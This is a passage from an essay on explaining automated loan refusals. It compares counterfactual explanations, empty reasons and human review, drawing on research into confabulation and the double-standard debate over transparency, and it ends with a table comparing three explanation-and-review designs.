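People seem to want something different from an explanation when they have to defend themselves. Before the main loan study, Yurrita and colleagues showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a fictional loan refusal. The most popular, with 43% of the votes, combined a counterfactual with numbers showing how much each input had counted, and people didn't complain that the numbers were hard to read. But when home-owners received a fictional letter accusing them of illegal renting, many found a similar list of numbers useless. The comparison isn't exact, because the letter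 was about fraud instead of a loan.

Researchers could learn more by surveying real applicants before and after they get their results, and by recording whether they appeal. Institutions already send enough refusal letters for such studies, and could randomly vary the explanation in them as long as every version met the legal requirements.

### When an empty reason satisfies people

Henning and Langenbach's empty reason gave people almost no information, since a public authority has to follow the applicable regulations anyway. It still raised the ratings of human decisions by 0.40 points and of automated ones by 0.30. When a human made the decision in the university case, it raised ratings about as much as the specific reasons did and more than the abstract rule did. The abstract rule was much longer in that case than in the others, so people may simply have disliked reading it.

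A sentence saying that a decision followed regulations is better than no explanation, if it is true. If a city has no daycare places and has made the right decision, the mother gains nothing from also believing that the official acted on a whim. A court could also test the claim that somebody followed the rules. Henning and Langenbach point out that agencies can easily add even very short reasons to automated letters.

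Soothing people with empty reasons becomes dangerous when the decision is wrong. In the earlier invented example, a lender wrongly refuses 200 people, of whom 30 appeal and 24 get their refusals corrected. If a soothing letter persuaded 10 of those 30 not to appeal, the lender would correct only 16 errors at the same success rate, while its customers rated it as fairer and complained less. The experiments don't show that empty reasons discourage appeals, because participants couldn't choose whether to appeal. But a lender that judged its letters by customer satisfaction couldn't tell if they did.

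People surveyed might well rate an informative letter lower than an uninformative one. A letter that mentioned the 8 months would make the loan applicant furious, while one saying only that the lender had followed its rules might not. She would rate the second letter higher, although only the first would help her get the loan.

Satisfaction should therefore count in an explanation's favour only when the decision deserves it. Yurrita and colleagues cite a similar standard, that people should rate a system as fair when it is. Researchers could test explanations against this standard by including some mistaken decisions and giving participants the true facts. A good explanation would lower the ratings of the mistaken decisions, while an empty one would probably raise the ratings of all the decisions. Neither of Yurrita's experiments varied whether the decision was correct, nor did Henning and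 Langenbach's.

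## Whether a human reviewer can supply the explanation that is owed

A customer may be satisfied without having received the explanation she was owed. Suppose the loan applicant appeals without sending a payslip. An officer reads her file, confirms the refusal and writes, "You owe €14,000 on an income of €30,000, and I don't think you could afford the repayments." His reason is sincere and sensible, but it explains only his own decision in April. The model refused her in March because her file wrongly listed 8 months in her job instead of 18.

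Whether the officer's answer is good enough depends on what she wants it for. In Taylor's example of a stolen car, an engineer may want an explanation of the forces that broke the window, while a friend of the thief wants to know why he stole it. A right to an explanation might serve at least four interests, and the officer serves some much better than others.

### Four things she might want

The officer's reason doesn't help her understand the refusal in March, because affordability played no part in that decision. He could look up what the model did and tell her, but he would be passing on a machine-generated explanation. He could add to it by finding out where the 8 months came from.

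The applicant may want an explanation so that she can plan. Huang and Grote report Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's view that people can pursue goals over time only if they can work out how society's rules will treat them. Even bad news can help her plan. Taylor points out that someone who loses a lottery at least knows there was nothing she could have done. But the officer's reason could mislead the applicant if the model will also decide her next application. She might spend a year paying off €4,000 of debt that the model ignores.

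To challenge the refusal, she needs evidence and someone who can act on it. The officer can reverse the decision, which a letter cannot do. But the reason he gives leads her to check her debts, when the error is in her job record.

Finally, she may think that the lender owes her reasons simply because it turned her down. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust and reject the idea that consent to the use of one's data is a single, completed transaction. On a view like this, the lender still has to answer to her after she has signed the application. The officer does best here, because he can speak for the lender and defend the refusal as right, while an attribution only describes how it came about. But if nobody at the lender considered her in March, the reasons he gives in April don't change that.

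### The case for each

A reviewer can hear facts that the model never had, such as an applicant's six years of on-time rent payments. He can also decide that a rule shouldn't apply. If the applicant asks why moving between two branches of the same company counts as starting a new job, software can show how many points she lost, but the reviewer can agree that the rule makes no sense in her case. He can also answer her follow-up questions, and his manager or a court can require him to justify his decision.

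Many people take this kind of review as the standard for algorithms. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found that people thought challenging an algorithm's decision required the same processes as challenging a person's. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they don't show what refused borrowers think. Real reviews can also be much worse than the ideal. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a platform's decision. Many had trouble with the process, and some complained they never got a reply.

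Software can explain every refusal immediately, at almost no cost, and in the same way for everyone. That matters most to people who never appeal, who made up 930 of the 1,000 people refused in the earlier invented example. If a review takes half an hour, reviewing all 1,000 cases would take 500 hours. Counterfactual explanations are also easy to follow. Huang and Grote cite research suggesting that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently.

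The best argument for the machine's explanation is that an auditor can check it by rerunning the model. An officer's explanation can't be checked this way, so the applicant has to rely on the officer knowing why he decided as he did.

### Whether people know why they decided

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, cast doubt on whether people can accurately report the reasons for their choices. In one experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

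Psychologists call this confabulation. According to a definition quoted in *Stranger than Fiction*, people confabulate when they don't know the answer to a question but give one anyway, without intending to deceive.

Another of the experiments is closer to a loan interview. People watched a teacher with a European accent act either warmly or coldly towards his students. Those who saw the cold version disliked his looks, mannerisms and accent, and said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact his coldness had made them dislike the traits. An officer who dislikes an applicant could similarly start to find her debts worrying, and then sincerely give them as the reason for his decision.

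Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly have caused it. People who had only read a description of some of the experiments gave much the same answers as those who had taken part. If this is right, an officer's explanation, like a bad machine-generated one, can be plausible without being faithful.

The experiments don't show that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might do better if they paid close attention while deciding.

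Johansson, Hall and colleagues later found that people will even defend choices they never made. As Peters (2022) describes in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, the researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked for reasons. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected, an effect the researchers call choice blindness.

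The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025). *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports five studies with 1,144 Americans. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size or plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies about homes and 0.57 in the one about films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44.

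About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their task easy. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned more for accurate answers, were worse than the participant at working out the weights. So participants probably knew something about their own thinking that they couldn't have learned just by observing their choices.

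These results are encouraging for a loan officer who assesses a short list of facts. But Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to notice how they were choosing, and asked about their general approach across 100 choices, not their reason for any one choice. They also didn't test for influences missing from the list, such as an applicant's accent. An officer could therefore be right that he cares most about debt and still not know why he refused a particular applicant. Officers would probably explain their decisions better if they wrote down their reasons while deciding.

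Peters defends human explanations differently, arguing that people who give a reason tend to act on it afterwards. When participants in the choice-blindness research saw the same faces again, they kept choosing the one they had given reasons for. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the change in participants' opinions lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons. An officer who tells one applicant that less than a year in a job counts against her may therefore apply that rule to the next applicant, even if it wasn't his real reason the first time. Explanation software, by contrast, describes a model without changing what the model will do.

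This helps the applicant plan if the same officer will decide again. It doesn't help her understand her refusal, because the officer's later consistency can't change what caused it. The experiments are also an awkward defence of human reasoning, since people became committed to reasons that the researchers had tricked them into giving. Peters adds that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, but a loan applicant sees only one decision, so she couldn't tell if the officer had done this.

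### The double-standard debate

If people are often wrong about their own reasons, it may be unfair to expect more of software. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that regulators do exactly this. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
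2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI systems be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but object to demands for the inner workings of a model. We usually explain people's behaviour by what they believe and want, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, we accept that as an explanation without asking which of her neurons fired. Zerilli and colleagues think attributions and counterfactuals explain software's decisions in a similar way, and that this should be enough.

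Zerilli and colleagues support premise 1 with research into human bias and with the limits of legal review. Judges give reasons, but higher courts rarely overturn their use of discretion or their view of whether a witness was honest. Zerilli and colleagues complain that a House of Lords committee nevertheless wanted to keep AI out of decisions that substantially affect people's lives unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation".

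Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reject premise 1 for some systems. A neural network that recognises dogs may rely on a combination of pixel colours that people have no word for. Any plain-language reason for its output is then only an approximation, and nobody can confirm that it is faithful. This objection is weaker for the applicant's lender, whose model uses income, debt and time in the job, than it would be for a model that scored a video interview.

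They also reject premise 2, because people design software and can change it, which they can't easily do with a brain. This makes people more responsible for what software does. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the control system, which pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would leave out what investigators needed to know, which was that the design relied so heavily on one sensor. Similarly, the applicant needs to know why the lender had a figure of 8 months for her time in her job and didn't check it, not just that the model "believed" it.

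Hill accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument and attacks premise 2. Human thinking is opaque in a familiar and fairly uniform way, so people know roughly what mistakes to expect. AI systems differ from each other and change quickly, and could discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. This is a good reason to watch them more closely, but it supports testing their results more than asking them for reasons. As Hill notes, plausible reasons could hide the problems people worry about.

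Zerilli and colleagues would set the standard of explanation by the stakes of the decision, whether a person or an AI makes it. They concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Karlan and Kugelberg make the related complaint that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy.

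Some public demand for transparency may rest on a mistake. Emma Young (2022), in a digest for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. But if officers are as opaque as software, a regulator could also respond by requiring more of officers.

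Premise 2 seems to me the weaker one.

 

A lender can test its model on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would soon notice the repeated files. It is reasonable to demand more testing of the model because more is possible, even if the model and the officer are equally opaque to the applicant. But this doesn't entitle the applicant to a longer explanation of a model's decision than of an officer's.

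### Reasons that a machine drafts and a person signs

The comparison gets harder when the officer's letter isn't his own work. Suppose a language model reads the applicant's file and drafts the sentence about affordability, and the officer signs the letter.

If the reviewer had already decided and told the software why, it only helped him with the wording. If he read the draft, checked it against the file and was persuaded, the reason is now his, although he didn't think of it. But if he had decided to refuse the applicant because of her short time in the job, or hadn't decided anything, the letter gives a reason that nobody acted on. She would get the same letter in all three cases.

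One way to tell them apart is to ask what the officer would have done if the reason had turned out to be false. Her debt really was a reason for his decision if he would have approved her on learning that she owed €4,000 instead of €14,000, but not if he would have asked the software for another draft.

In choice blindness experiments, some people defended a face they hadn't chosen. Officers might also defend a reason they didn't have, especially if it is well written and has their name under it. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't involve signing official letters. A lender could test it by having officers write one line about their reasons before they see the draft letter, then comparing that line with the draft. If the officer wrote "only 8 months in job" and the letter is about affordability, the lender shouldn't send it.

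Courts have already had to deal with the use of AI in their own written decisions. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute that he decided without a hearing. He said he had checked the summaries and hadn't used AI for legal research. "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material," he wrote. The parties knew what the software had done and who was responsible for it, and they could compare his reasons with their own written arguments.

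That year, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. In October they told a senator that members of their staff had used AI tools to help prepare the orders. Both said the orders had gone out before their chambers had finished the usual checks. The lawyers in those cases noticed the errors and could complain to the judge, but a borrower who gets one letter and hasn't seen her file is much less likely to notice an error.

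A signature shows who is responsible for the reasons, but not that anyone made the decision for those reasons. To show that, the lender would need to keep the draft, the officer's changes and a note of what he looked at.

### Three designs for the loan applicant

The lender could offer only an explanation, only a review, or an explanation followed by a review. In this example, the explanation shows her the entries in her file and how they affected her score.

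With only an explanation, she sees the 8 months and knows the figure is wrong. She can't appeal, but she can reapply with her payslip and will probably get the loan. For a borrower, that may be nearly as good as winning an appeal. Reapplying would be little use to someone who had lost a job or a visa, because it doesn't undo the harm. It also wouldn't help the borrower if she objected to the rule itself, since the model would apply the same rule.

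With only a review, she has to appeal without knowing what went wrong. The officer will find the error if he asks everyone who appeals for payslips. Otherwise he will probably miss it, and may send her the letter about her debts. The 930 people who don't appeal won't learn anything.

With both, she reads the explanation and sends the payslip. The officer then reruns the model, which now approves her. European law also assumes this order.

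| What she wants | Explanation only | Review only | Explanation, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| To understand the refusal | Yes, if it is faithful | Only if the officer looks up what the model did | Yes, and the officer can find out where the error came from |
| To plan | Yes, while the model stays the same | Poorly, if the model decides next time | Yes |
| To challenge the refusal | She has evidence but nobody to send it to | She has somebody to ask but may not know what to send | Yes |
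| To hear reasons from someone who answers for them | No | Yes, if the reasons are his own | Yes, on the same condition |

The combination takes less work than it seems to, because software can write all 1,000 explanations and officers need to review only the cases of people who object. But some people will object only because the letter revealed an error, so the lender should expect more appeals than if it offered only a review.

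The officer's reply has to distinguish the March refusal from his own decision. If he approves her, he should tell her both that the refusal relied on a false entry and why she now qualifies. If he wants to refuse her on a new ground, such as affordability, he should tell her before he decides and let her respond. Otherwise she could prove that the lender was wrong about her job and still lose on a point that nobody had raised.
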